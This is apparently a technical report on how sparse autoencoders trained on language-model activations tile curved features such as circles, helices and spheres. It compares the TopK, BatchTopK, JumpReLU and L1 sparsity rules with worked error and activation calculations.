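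With real encoders, the saving is smaller than in this example. TopK selects the largest scores, which aren't necessarily those of the latents that would remove the most error. If the scores were plain dot products, ten of the 24 circle latents would score above 0.3 for a point at 37.5 degrees and crowd out the weak feature. To prevent this, the encoder has to make the scores fall off more steeply around each direction, which distorts the activations. Even then, two neighbouring latents have equal scores midway between their directions, so if TopK selects one it will probably select the other too, and only k = 1 guarantees a single active latent.

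### Sharing slots across inputs

A fixed k also fits badly when inputs differ in complexity. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five synthetic clusters with dimensions from 6 to 126. TopK used about the same number of latents on all five. Its error on a cluster fell below a fifth of that cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could use more latents on the more complex clusters. Gao and colleagues had already suggested that limiting the average number of active latents would be better than limiting the number on each input.

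BatchTopK does this during training. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs. An input that needs few latents can then leave more for the others. In one of their SAEs, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80. With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did.

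The selection depends on which inputs are in the same batch, which would be awkward after training. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, which they set by taking the smallest activation kept in each batch and averaging over many batches. This gives a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this procedure for all its SAEs, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives it as the standard form of the method.

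BatchTopK replaces TopK's separate penalty for each input with one shared across the batch, which *Priors in Time* represents as a single multiplier. Under TopK, a circle on a simple input can use a second slot without penalty. BatchTopK could give that slot to a more complex input, so using it carries a penalty on every input, and tiling can be worthwhile even on inputs that contain only the circle. If the smallest surviving activation is 0.3, the implied penalty is about 0.3², or 0.09, by the same reasoning that gave a JumpReLU threshold of √μ.

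BatchTopK's common threshold also limits how well it can use a tiling. JumpReLU can give 24 circle latents a threshold of 0.991 and leave other latents at 0.3. Because BatchTopK applies one cutoff to all latents, its circle latents need steeper scores to fire on separate arcs, which causes the same distortion as under TopK.

### The regions each rule can carve out

So far we have assumed that a latent can fire on whichever arc gives the lowest loss. Hindupur and colleagues asked which regions of activation space a latent can fire in under each rule.

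With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a fixed threshold. The inputs that make it fire form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a plane, that boundary is a straight line. The half-space depends only on the latent's own weights and threshold, so other latents don't affect it.

Under TopK, a latent fires when its score is among the k highest. If the scores are plain dot products, multiplying the input by a positive number scales them all equally and preserves their ranking, so which latents fire depends only on the input's direction. Hindupur and colleagues describe the regions where latents fire as unions of hyperpyramids, the many-dimensional equivalent of wedges, with their tips at the origin or at the SAE's offset. Adding a latent can shrink the regions of its neighbours.

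Hindupur and colleagues tested the difference on six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, with their centres alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. Each near cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three far ones, so any straight line with a near cluster on one side also has at least one far cluster on that side. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well the best latents matched single clusters. The score is 1 when a latent fires on all of a cluster and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near one.

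TopK scored about the same on both kinds of cluster, but not especially well on either. Angular regions should have separated the clusters easily, since no two lie in the same direction. Evidently, a rule can allow flexible regions that training doesn't use. Hindupur and colleagues designed a different encoder that compares distances instead of dot products, and it scored 1 on both kinds.

Bhalla and colleagues saw similar shapes in SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B. They coloured the space around the days of the week according to which latent was most active. The boundaries were angular for TopK and closer to straight cuts for L1. The colouring is useful for picturing the regions, but it provides little evidence about tiling because the days are separate clusters.

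On a centred circle with a fixed radius, JumpReLU's straight boundary and the wedge from TopK with k = 1 each select a single arc, so either method can divide the circle evenly among any number of latents. The methods differ when points at the same angle can have different lengths, because which side of a straight boundary a point falls on depends on its length as well as its direction.

### The three rules compared

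The table assumes a circle of radius one, with N evenly spaced latents.

| Rule | What it charges for | When tiling pays | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Total activation, at λ per unit | At any N, though the gain still available is only about λπ²/(3N²) | Rarer features that need the latents, and an encoder that can't produce the ideal activations |
| TopK | Nothing directly, but each input has only k slots | When k = 1, or when other features compete for the slots; with one slot, the gain still available is about π²/(3N²) | A free second slot, which lets four latents reconstruct the circle exactly |
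| JumpReLU | Each active latent, at a flat price μ | At any N; once N passes about π/√μ, the gain still available is about π²/(3N²) | Rarer features that need the latents, and thresholds that have to match closely |

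## A circle whose radius varies

All the points on the circles so far lie at the same distance from the origin. Real features also vary in strength, and a stronger feature puts the point further out along the same ray. When Michaud and colleagues added this variation to their toy data, their SAEs stopped tiling. This is the strongest evidence that tiling may be uncommon in real models, although the SAEs may have stopped tiling because of the encoder rather than the training objective.

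### The experiment

Michaud and colleagues sampled points with lengths between 0.5 and 2. In a plane, such points fill a wide band around the origin. They trained SAEs of many sizes on each shape separately. Training ran for 12,000 steps of 2,048 points each, with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001. One set used ReLU with an L1 penalty at λ = 0.1, and the other used JumpReLU with a smooth penalty.

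Both sets stopped improving at about two latents per embedding dimension, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues think these SAEs probably learned the subspace code, with a positive and a negative latent for each axis.

This result bears on Michaud and colleagues' worry that common curved features take latents away from rarer ones. If the loss stops falling after four latents, the autoencoder gains nothing by using a fifth on the circle, however common the circle is. They call this "arguably our most important observation" and conclude that feature manifolds may cause no trouble in practice if real features vary in length like this, but they leave open whether real features do.

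The JumpReLU runs add less independent evidence than they seem to. Their penalty applies tanh to each activation, and tanh is nearly linear for small inputs. At the chosen settings, an activation of 2 adds a penalty of 0.197, compared with 0.2 under L1 at λ = 0.1. Both sets of SAEs were therefore penalized for total activation, and neither set was trained with a fixed penalty per active latent.

### The objective still rewards tiling

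Doubling the length of a point doubles every activation in its exact reconstruction, so the L1 saving from tiling doubles too. If lengths are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, the average length is 1.25. At λ = 0.1, the best average loss with four latents is 0.154, and the lowest possible loss with any number of latents is 0.1225. Tiling can therefore reduce the loss by up to 0.032, compared with 0.025 on the unit circle, which is about a fifth of the four-latent loss in both cases.

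The ray result gives the same answer. Dorrell showed that an ideal L1 dictionary needs one latent per ray. Points at the same angle lie on the same ray whatever their length, so varying the length doesn't change the number of rays.

So the plateau can't come from the objective alone. A general failure of training is also unlikely, because the same researchers' SAEs did tile circles of fixed radius. The encoder is the more plausible cause.

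### A threshold that ignores length

Suppose a ReLU or JumpReLU latent scores each input by its dot product with the latent's direction, and fires within an angle α of that direction on the unit circle. Its threshold is then cos α, whatever the length of the input. A point of length r and angle φ from the direction has a score of r cos φ, so at length r the latent fires within

arccos(cos α / r)

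of its direction. If cos α is greater than r, it never fires.

| Firing angle at length 1 | At length 0.5 | At length 0.9 | At length 1.1 | At length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | never | never | 29° | 61° |
| 30° | never | 16° | 38° | 64° |
| 60° | only at 0° | 56° | 63° | 76° |
| 90° | 90° | 90° | 90° | 90° |

Only a latent that fires on exactly half the circle fires on the same arc at every radius. The four-latent code consists of such latents, apart from a small offset for shrinkage.

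Narrow arcs also distort the activations when the radius varies. When the input lies exactly along its direction, the ReLU latent in the first row exceeds its threshold by 0.034 at length 1 and by 1.034 at length 2, so its activation grows thirtyfold while the input doubles. JumpReLU avoids this disproportionate growth, but in the 24-latent tiling with thresholds of 0.991, about eight latents fire at length 2, each with nearly its full activation, and the reconstruction is more than five times too long. No latent fires when the input's length is below 0.991.

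Separate latents for short and long points would not solve this. A latent whose threshold is low enough to fire on short points also fires on long points in the same direction, and over a wider arc.

Removing the encoder's offset makes every activation grow in proportion to length, but it also takes away the advantage of extra latents. Let eᵢ be the encoder weights of latent i, so that its activation is max(eᵢ·x, 0). Suppose the SAE reconstructs both x and −x exactly. Since max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0) = t for any number t, subtracting the second reconstruction from the first gives

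(e₁·x)d₁ + (e₂·x)d₂ + … + (eₘ·x)dₘ = 2x

This holds throughout a plane only if the dot products eᵢ·dᵢ add up to 4. The decoder directions have length one, so the lengths of the eᵢ must add up to at least 4. The average of max(eᵢ·x, 0) over the unit circle is the length of eᵢ divided by π. The average total activation is therefore at least 4/π, or 1.273, however many latents the SAE has. The four-latent code reaches this minimum.

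A small threshold is a possible compromise. Suppose evenly spaced ReLU latents share one scale and one threshold, and lengths are again spread evenly from 0.5 to 2. At λ = 0.1, the lowest average loss is about 0.152 even with unlimited latents, compared with 0.154 for four latents. This encoder can therefore lower the loss by about 0.002, while ideal activations would lower it by 0.032. On a circle of fixed radius, the same kind of encoder can get as close as desired to the full reduction by using ever narrower arcs.

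A saving that small would look like a plateau on a loss curve, so the fixed threshold is a likely explanation for the result. It is unproven because the last calculation covers only symmetrical arrangements, and a trained SAE could give its latents different thresholds. Better solutions may also exist that gradient descent misses once the length varies.

### The gap between the encoder and optimal inference

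This difficulty is an example of the amortisation gap, which is the gap between the activations an encoder produces and the best ones available. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to a circle, but their experiments suggest a way to test this explanation, because one of their alternative encoders is an ordinary neural network with a hidden layer.

For the circle, a hidden layer is enough to remove the gap in exact reconstruction. Take one latent and its two neighbours. Let u be the linear score that is zero at one neighbour's direction and one at the latent's own, and let v be the same with the other neighbour. The latent's ideal activation is

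max(min(u, v), 0)

A hidden layer of ReLUs can compute the minimum. The formula has no offset, so the latent fires on the same arc at every length, and its activation grows in proportion to the length. Training this encoder on Michaud and colleagues' data, with the L1 penalty unchanged, would test the explanation directly. If the loss kept falling beyond four latents, the one-layer encoder would be the cause of the earlier plateau. If the loss still levelled off, and training could find the formula, the explanation would need revising.

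O'Neill and colleagues found that such encoders can do better in practice. They compared inference methods on synthetic data with 16 directions in eight dimensions and three active at a time, holding the true directions fixed. The hidden-layer encoder's activations correlated with the true ones almost 10% better than the SAE's did. Optimising the activations separately for each input, starting from the SAE's activations, did better still.

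O'Neill and colleagues also trained each kind of encoder, with its own decoder, on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The hidden-layer version had a normalised error of 0.055 with an average of 31 active latents, and the ordinary SAE had an error of 0.061 with 36. An iterative method had a higher error, 0.070, but only about 19 latents above a small cutoff. They say they had not optimised this method for the scale of the experiment. An iterative test on the circle would therefore have to check that the inference has converged, because otherwise a plateau could reflect poor inference.

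Matching pursuit is another way to choose activations step by step. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built it into an SAE encoder, which they call MP-SAE. The encoder begins with the whole input as its remainder and repeats these operations:

1. It computes the dot product of every decoder direction with the remainder and picks the latent with the largest.
2. It uses that dot product as the latent's activation.
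3. It subtracts the latent's contribution, and the next step works on what is left.

Each step of matching pursuit leaves a remainder perpendicular to the direction just used, and the error never increases. The number of steps limits the number of active latents. Changing only the input's length scales every dot product by the same factor, so matching pursuit picks the same latents at every length.

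Matching pursuit doesn't minimise total activation, however. For a point of length one at 35 degrees and the 24-latent tiling, it first picks the latent at 30 degrees, with activation 0.996. The remainder points towards 120 degrees, so the second step picks the latent there, with activation 0.087. The total is 1.083, whereas the latents at 30 and 45 degrees can represent the same point with a total of only 1.008. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that each choice is only locally best. They designed the encoder for hierarchical concepts, such as a category and its subcategories, not to minimise L1.

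With two steps, matching pursuit also reconstructs every point in the plane exactly from four latents, so an MP-SAE would gain nothing by tiling. With one step it would benefit from tiling, as would a TopK SAE with k = 1 and no encoder offset, which chooses its latent by direction alone. For lengths spread evenly from 0.5 to 2, the mean squared error with one active latent is 0.32 for four latents, 0.087 for eight and 0.010 for 24. If the fixed threshold caused the plateau, this TopK SAE should keep improving as latents are added well beyond four. If it doesn't, varying lengths must hinder training for some other reason. Bhalla and colleagues used a TopK encoder without an offset in their synthetic experiments, but they rescaled their circles to a fixed radius.

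This test would change the objective as well as the encoder, so the hidden-layer encoder with L1 is the cleaner comparison. In either case, the new inference method has to be part of training. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a change of inference after training, on the language models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Its decoder directions have few non-zero entries, to save storage. The paper keeps the trained directions fixed and replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which recalculates the activations of all the chosen latents each time it adds one.

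This largely closed the encoder gap, but processed about 13,000 tokens per second instead of 1.8 million, which helps explain why one-layer encoders remain attractive. The experiment only improved inference on four fixed directions, so it can't show whether training would have spread more directions around the circle.

### How much real circles vary

The lengths in the toy example differ by a factor of four. Whether that is realistic depends on the feature and on where in the text one measures it.

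Michaud and colleagues point to the cone-like circles that Engels and colleagues found in SAE reconstructions. Some of the variation in radius could therefore come from the SAE itself. Gupta and colleagues instead measured Llama-3.1-8B's own activations for days of the week.

One of their experiments varied how certain a sentence was about the day, from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday" to an even split. They measured the activation's position at the full stop, in a late layer. Its average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller with an even split than in the most certain sentences. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the radius of their reference ring. The angle to the nearest day hardly changed, so uncertainty moved the activation inwards along a ray. The toy data has the same kind of variation, but much more of it.

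At the weekday token in ordinary web text, activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii. Subtracting the shift that context gives to all seven days reduced this to 0.23, which includes variation in both angle and length. Length therefore probably varied less at this token than in the toy data, where the standard deviation is about 35% of the mean if lengths are evenly spread. Further along in the text, the ring shrank to roughly a tenth of its size, but by then the day was hard to decode, so these points may be weak evidence of how an SAE encodes it.

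The shared shift may matter more for tiling than the change in radius. A latent's score includes everything that lies along its encoder weights, including any part of the shift that does. The latent that fires within 15 degrees has a margin of only 0.034 ring radii at its own direction, far less than the typical shift. A tiling that fine would not work reliably even with a constant radius, unless the encoder can estimate the shift from other parts of the activation and subtract it.

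One latent for each of the seven days would be more robust. With even spacing, a neighbouring day scores 62% as high as the latent's own day, so a single threshold can separate the two as long as lengths differ by less than a factor of 1.6. The average fall from 0.56 to 0.43 is a factor of 1.3, so uncertainty alone would not necessarily break this code.

The cone shape that Engels and colleagues noticed could change the conclusion for finer tilings too. In the toy data, length is a nonlinear function of the two coordinates, so a one-layer encoder can't compute it. On a cone, a third coordinate h rises in proportion to the circle's radius. A latent can then use the score

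dᵢ·x − h cos α

where dᵢ is a unit direction in the circle's plane and h is scaled to equal the radius. The amount subtracted now grows with the radius, so the latent fires within α of its direction at every strength. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute this without any offset.

The plateau may therefore depend on the toy data having no such coordinate. Adding a coordinate equal to the length, and changing nothing else, would test this. If real circular features usually have a separate direction for their strength, varying strength would protect against tiling much less than Michaud and colleagues' result suggests.

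## A helix and the effect of curvature

A slice of the weekday cone at a fixed strength is a circle whose centre lies away from the origin, because the third coordinate is positive all the way round. On a circle centred at the origin, two neighbouring latents can reconstruct every point between them exactly, but on an off-centre circle or a helix they leave a small error. The size of that error depends on curvature, though not the curvature visible in a plot of the curve.

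### Curvature seen from the origin

A latent reconstructs points along a ray from the origin, so which latents suit a point depends only on its direction. Dividing every point on a curve by its length projects the curve onto the unit sphere. Two latents span a plane through the origin, which cuts the sphere in a great circle, like the equator on a globe. Two neighbouring latents can therefore reconstruct the projection without error only if it follows a great circle.

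Let κ be the rate at which the projection turns away from a great circle, per unit of length on the sphere. (Geometers call this geodesic curvature.) For a circle whose points all lie at an angle α from an axis through the origin,

κ = cos α / sin α

This is 0 for a centred circle, where α is 90 degrees, and 1 when α is 45 degrees.

κ can be very different from the curve's ordinary curvature. A circle of radius 0.1 centred on the origin has ten times the ordinary curvature of one of radius 1, yet κ is 0 for both. κ is also 0 for an ellipse around the origin and for a straight line that misses the origin, since each lies in a plane through the origin. Lifting a centred circle along its axis leaves its shape unchanged but raises κ from 0 to the height of the lift divided by the radius.

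Strictly, the origin here is the SAE's constant offset. The SAE uses the same offset for all inputs, so it can't centre every curved feature separately. A circle will be off-centre whenever the feature also adds a fixed vector, such as one that marks a token as a weekday, whatever the day. This is probably common.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, describe a similar mechanism for SAEs in general. Near any point, a few latents can at best match the manifold's tangent plane, and the manifold deviates from that plane in proportion to its curvature times the squared distance. They measure curvature in activation space, without projecting first, and test it separately from intrinsic dimension. A centred circle would count as curved by their measure, although two latents per point can reconstruct it perfectly. Curvature measured with and without projection may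 well rise and fall together in real activations, but the two aren't interchangeable.

### The error with one latent and with two

Suppose latents have directions on the projected curve, a distance h apart, and the data are spread evenly along it. With one active latent, a point at distance t from the nearest direction has a squared error of sin²t, or about t². As t runs from 0 to h/2, the average is

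h²/12

This contains no κ. On a centred circle h is 2π/N, which gives the π²/(3N²) found for TopK with k = 1.

With two active latents, put the neighbours at t = 0 and t = h. Between them the curve bulges away from the great circle that joins them by about κt(h − t)/2, just as a shallow arc bulges away from its chord. Squaring this and averaging over the gap gives

κ²h⁴/120

Halving the spacing therefore divides the one-latent error by four and the two-latent error by 16. Both formulas apply to points of length one when h is small. For a point of length ρ, the squared error is ρ² times as large.

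The constant 120 also appears in *Optimal Piecewise Linear Function Approximation for GPU-based Applications* (Berjón, Gallego and colleagues, 2015), a computer vision paper that replaces smooth functions with joined straight segments. In its formula, the function's second derivative takes the place of κ. The paper also shows that the segments fit better if their ends may leave the curve, which changes the 120 to 720. An SAE can do the same by moving every direction κh²/12 towards the side where the curve bulges, which spreads the error between the middle of each gap and its ends.

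### Earlier work on neighbouring directions

In *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, Yu, Zhang and Gong (2009) approximated each datapoint by a weighted sum of nearby "anchor points". They proved that the number of anchors needed for a given accuracy depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, not the dimension of the surrounding space. On a manifold with well-defined curvature, their error bound scales with the square of the anchor spacing, so the squared error scales with the fourth power, as in the formula for two latents.

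The weights on the anchors must add up to one, so on a centred circle two anchors can only reach the straight chord between them. But an SAE's activations can have any total, so it can stretch the chord out to the arc. This is why κ replaces ordinary curvature for an SAE.

Yu and colleagues also warned that a sparse code need not be local. They defined a function on a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and tried to predict it from codes with 128 anchors and 500 labelled points. With learned anchors, the prediction error was 4.66 for ordinary sparse coding and 0.20 for their method, which adds a penalty for using distant anchors. Plots for a fixed set of anchors showed that sparse coding gave weight to anchors far from the data.

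The argument that L1 favours neighbours assumes non-negative activations and directions of equal length. The sparse coding in this experiment had neither, so its result doesn't contradict the argument. Long anchors need smaller weights, so an L1 penalty can favour them even when they are far away. An SAE might still do badly on the roll, because the roll's layers lie behind one another when seen from the middle, and a latent can distinguish two points on the same ray only by the size of its activation.

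*The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) starts from a case where sparse coding does tile a manifold. Dictionaries learned from natural images consist mostly of small oriented edges at many positions, angles and scales. Chen and colleagues treat these edges as landmarks on a four-dimensional manifold, with two coordinates for position, one for orientation and one for scale. An edge that falls between landmarks activates a cluster of them, and their weights interpolate its position on the manifold.

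The dictionary loses the order of the landmarks, because a list of directions doesn't record which ones are neighbours. Chen and colleagues recover this order with a second, linear stage, trained on video so that smooth motion becomes as straight a path as possible. So a tiling can keep the geometry of a manifold, but recovering it requires reading the latents together.

### A circle at 45 degrees from its axis

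A circle on the unit sphere with α = 45° has κ = 1 and length 2π sin 45°, or about 4.44. Suppose the mean squared error must be at most 0.0001.

With one active latent, setting h²/12 = 0.0001 gives a spacing of h = 0.0346, which requires 129 latents. With two active latents, setting h⁴/120 = 0.0001 gives a spacing of h = 0.331, which requires 14 latents. Nine latents are enough if their directions can lie off the circle, each about 1.2 degrees further from the axis.

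Three latents that are all active at every point reconstruct the feature with no error. Their directions have to surround the circle, evenly spaced at about 63.4 degrees from the axis, so that every point on the circle is a non-negative combination of the three. If the directions lay on the circle itself, the arcs between them would fall outside the triangle they form, and reconstructing those points would need negative activations. The centred circle needed four latents because its coordinates change sign. Here the fixed part of the feature keeps all three activations from going negative, so each is a weighted sum of the input that a one-layer encoder computes exactly.

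The three training rules treat these options differently:

- TopK with k = 1 rewards ever finer spacing and ignores κ. With k = 2 it rewards tiling until the error κ²h⁴/120 becomes negligible. With k = 3 or more, and no other features present, the three-latent code is already perfect.
- JumpReLU with a price μ of 0.0001 per active latent gives the same numbers as the example. Pairs beat the three-latent code on average from 14 latents, and single latents beat pairs from 129. At a price of 0.01 the changes come at five and 13.
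- L1 compares total activation, which is 1.58 at every point for the three-latent code and close to 1 for a fine tiling. Tiling can thus save up to 37%, compared with 21% on the centred circle.

Under L1, κ matters less than one might expect. For a tiling with pairs, the average total activation exceeds 1 by about h²/12, whatever the value of κ. Before shrinkage, the loss above the floor is therefore about

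λh²/12 + κ²h⁴/120

With 14 latents and λ = 0.1, the first term is ten times the second. The large reduction in L1 is mainly due to the high total activation of the three-latent code, while curvature hardly affects the spacing of a fine tiling.

Variation in strength doesn't prevent tiling of this circle if the component along the fixed direction grows with the rest of the feature, because the points then fill a cone like the weekday one.

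### More latents at the bends

Most curves bend more in some places than in others, so even spacing wastes latents. On a short stretch where the spacing is h, adding one latent reduces the total two-latent error by an amount proportional to κ²h⁵. In the best arrangement this saving is the same everywhere, since otherwise moving a latent would help. So κ²h⁵ is constant, and the number of latents per unit length is proportional to

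κ^(2/5)

The number of latents on a stretch grows as the two-fifths power of its curvature, so a stretch that bends 32 times as sharply gets four times as many latents. Berjón and colleagues derived the same power for their line segments.

The rule applies to unit-norm data spread evenly along the projected curve, when pairs of latents reconstruct the data and their error dominates the loss. When only one latent is active at a time, adding a latent to the dictionary reduces the loss in proportion to h³, so even spacing is best. Even spacing is also best under L1, to a first approximation. Extra latents should therefore appear at the bends with TopK at k = 2, or with JumpReLU when the sparsity penalty makes pairs the best choice. Evenly spaced latents in an L1 SAE would not be evidence against the theory.

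### A helix with three turns

A helix combines a quantity that repeats with one that grows, and years have both. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found some latents that fire every tenth year and others that encode the decade.

*Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) uses a helix to compare ordinary, non-sparse autoencoders. A point's height determines its position along the helix, so a linear encoder can capture that position with one number. A nonlinear decoder reconstructed the helix perfectly from this number. With a linear decoder, the output was confined to a line for one hidden unit or a plane for two, and did not match the helix. An SAE also has a linear decoder, so it must either use the whole three-dimensional subspace or switch between many small sets of latents.

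Write the helix as (r cos θ, r sin θ, aθ). In three dimensions, the curvature after projection is

κ = ‖x‖³ |det(x, x′, x″)| / ‖x × x′‖³

where the primes are derivatives with respect to θ. For the helix, the determinant is ar²θ. When the climb is slow compared with the radius, the whole expression is close to a|θ|/r, the height above or below the origin divided by the radius. Each turn behaves much like an off-centre circle at the same height.

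For example, if r = 1, a = 0.1 and θ runs from −3π to 3π, the helix makes three turns and rises from a height of −0.94 to 0.94. In the middle κ is zero, and at the ends it is about 0.94, nearly as large as for the circle at 45 degrees.

The subspace code has six latents, a positive and a negative one for each coordinate, and three are active at almost every point. It is exact however many turns the helix has. For a squared error of 0.0001, a tiling needs about 546 latents if they fire singly or 35 if they fire in pairs. The calculation for pairs also has to include the points' distances from the origin, which are greater at the ends of the helix than in the middle. The best arrangement of the 35 latents puts about eight of the gaps between them in the middle turn and 13 in each of the outer turns. Equal steps in θ would require 39 latents, so spacing the latents according to the curvature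 helps only modestly.

The L1 penalty clearly favors tiling here. The subspace code has an average total activation of 1.74, and no code can go below 1.13, the average length of the points, so the largest possible reduction is 35%.

These results depend on the helix's position relative to the origin. If the helix started at the origin's height and rose from there, its shape would be the same, but κ would reach about 1.9 at the top. Five latents would then span the subspace, because the height would never be negative.

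### Rippled curves

A helix stays within three dimensions however long it is, but other curves with one intrinsic dimension bend through many more. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found such a curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It represents how many characters the model has written since the last line break. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions held 95% of the variation among these averages, and the curve twisted through all six.

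Gurnee and colleagues explain the twisting as a compromise between giving nearby counts similar activations and making distant counts easy to tell apart. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, while a single line would leave neighbouring counts too close together. A curve that folds back and forth through a few dimensions keeps neighbours close and separates most other pairs.

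They illustrated this with a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippled loop. Allowing more dimensions, or narrowing the range of attraction, made the loop bend more. In three dimensions, the loop resembled the seam of a baseball.

Other work derives similar shapes from the statistics of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) starts from words, such as the names of months, whose tendency to occur together depends only on how far apart the things they name are. The resulting word vectors consist of waves of different frequencies, and the lowest-frequency waves are the largest. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding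 Geometry*. In the cyclic case, the theory gives circles and the saddle-shaped loops that they call "Pringle" manifolds.

A loop of this kind with three frequencies has the coordinates

(a₁ cos t, a₁ sin t, a₂ cos 2t, a₂ sin 2t, a₃ cos 3t, a₃ sin 3t)

If the squares of the three amplitudes add up to one, every point lies on the unit sphere. Let M₂ be the sum of j²aⱼ² over the three frequencies j, and M₄ the sum of j⁴aⱼ². The loop's length is 2π√M₂, and its curvature is given by

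κ² = M₄/M₂² − 1

With equal amplitudes the length is 13.6 and κ is 0.71. Adding more frequencies of the same amplitude makes the loop longer but never raises κ above about 0.9. So the number of latents in a tiling with pairs grows roughly in proportion to the number of frequencies, and only two latents are active at each point.

The subspace code also grows with the number of frequencies, n. It has 4n latents, and 2n of them are active at almost every point. If the frequencies have equal amplitudes, its total activation averages (4/π)√n, which is 2.21 for three frequencies, while the total for a fine tiling stays near 1. Adding frequencies therefore makes both L1 and a fixed penalty per active latent favour tiling more strongly. Under TopK, the subspace code is exact only if 2n of the k active slots are available for it.

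The table compares the curves at a mean squared error of 0.0001. The last column gives the largest reduction in average total activation that tiling could achieve.

| Curve | κ | Latents firing singly | Latents firing in pairs | Subspace code | Largest L1 saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred circle | 0 | 182 | 4, with no error | 4 latents, 2 active | 21% |
| Circle at 45° | 1 | 129 | 14 | 3 latents, 3 active | 37% |
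| Three-turn helix | 0 to 0.94 | 546 | 35 | 6 latents, 3 active | 35% |
| Three frequencies, equal amplitudes | 0.71 | 392 | 35 | 12 latents, 6 active | 55% |
| Three frequencies, amplitudes in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3 | 1.06 | 270 | 30 | 12 latents, 6 active | 50% |

Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse dictionary with ten million latents, a relative of an SAE. Ten of these latents tiled the character-count curve, covering the 150 counts with two or three active at a time. Their combined output followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions, much as joined straight segments would. Bhalla and colleagues likewise describe SAE reconstructions of curves in Llama-3.1-8B as piecewise linear.

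This fits the calculation for pairs well, but it is weaker evidence for the rule about bends. The latents for high counts covered wider ranges than those for low counts. However, the model's representation also becomes less precise as the count rises, which could explain the difference even if curvature had no effect on the dictionary.

### Interpolation in place of a finer grid

Signal processing researchers encountered the same problem when trying to find when a known waveform occurs in a recording. Shifting a waveform in time doesn't change its length as a vector, so all the shifted copies lie on a sphere, and by symmetry the curve they form bends equally everywhere. The standard method, basis pursuit, fills a dictionary with copies at closely spaced times and applies an L1 penalty.

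*Recovery of Sparse Translation-Invariant Signals With Continuous Basis Pursuit* (Ekanadham, Tranchina and Simoncelli, 2011) shows why a finer grid doesn't give one active copy per event. When an event falls between two grid times, its amplitude can be split between the neighbouring copies with little effect on the error or the penalty. In the paper's example, the L1 penalty turned one of them off only when it was strong enough to spoil the reconstruction.

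Duval and Peyré (2015) later proved a sharper version in *Sparse Spikes Deconvolution on Thin Grids*. Under certain conditions, with little noise and a suitably weak penalty, L1 on a fine grid turns every true event into two neighbouring ones, even when the event falls exactly on a grid point. The theorem assumes a fixed dictionary and no trained encoder, so it doesn't cover SAEs. Its result agrees with the circle calculation, where an average of 1.95 latents stayed active in the 24-latent tiling.

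Ekanadham and colleagues kept the grid coarse and added directions that move a copy along the curve. Their simpler version pairs each waveform with its derivative. The derivative's coefficient may be positive or negative, but a constraint limits it to shifts of at most half a grid step. The L1 penalty applies only to the waveform's coefficient, so moving an event within that range doesn't increase the penalty.

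The more accurate version uses an arc of a circle through three neighbouring points on the curve. Three functions together represent the arc, and constraints keep their combination close to it. The penalty again applies only to the amplitude. In this report's terms, each arc is part of an off-centre circle, and the three functions are a small subspace code for one bend.

In simulations at four noise levels, with 500 trials per setting, the arcs gave the best trade-off between error and sparsity, followed by the derivatives and then the plain grid. The arcs and derivatives could both work with much wider spacing than the grid needed.

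The gain comes from the objective of continuous basis pursuit, which treats three directions as a single event with a position. A standard SAE cannot do this because it penalises each latent's activation separately. However, continuous basis pursuit requires the waveform to be known in advance and a constrained optimisation problem to be solved for each recording, whereas an SAE must learn its directions and encode an input in one pass.

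## Spheres and the effect of intrinsic dimension

Latents that tile a feature have to spread out in as many directions as the feature has intrinsic dimensions, which is one for a curve, however much it twists, and two for a surface. Spheres are convenient for testing the effect of dimension because they exist in every dimension and look the same from every point. In higher dimensions, tiling a sphere has a larger benefit but requires many more latents.

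### The reward and the price

The unit sphere in D dimensions is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin. It has embedding dimension D and intrinsic dimension m = D − 1. The circle is the case D = 2, and the ordinary sphere is the case D = 3.

The subspace code has a positive and a negative latent for each coordinate, so D of its 2D latents are active at almost every point. Its total activation is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. Each of the D coordinates typically has a size of around 1/√D, so the total grows roughly as √D, while the minimum stays at 1 for every D.

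| Embedding dimension D | Intrinsic dimension m | Latents in the subspace code | Average total activation | Largest L1 saving from tiling | Growth in latents that halves the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.27 | 21% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.50 | 33% | 2 times |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 1.70 | 41% | 2.8 times |
| 6 | 5 | 12 | 2.04 | 51% | 5.7 times |
| 8 | 7 | 16 | 2.33 | 57% | 11.3 times |

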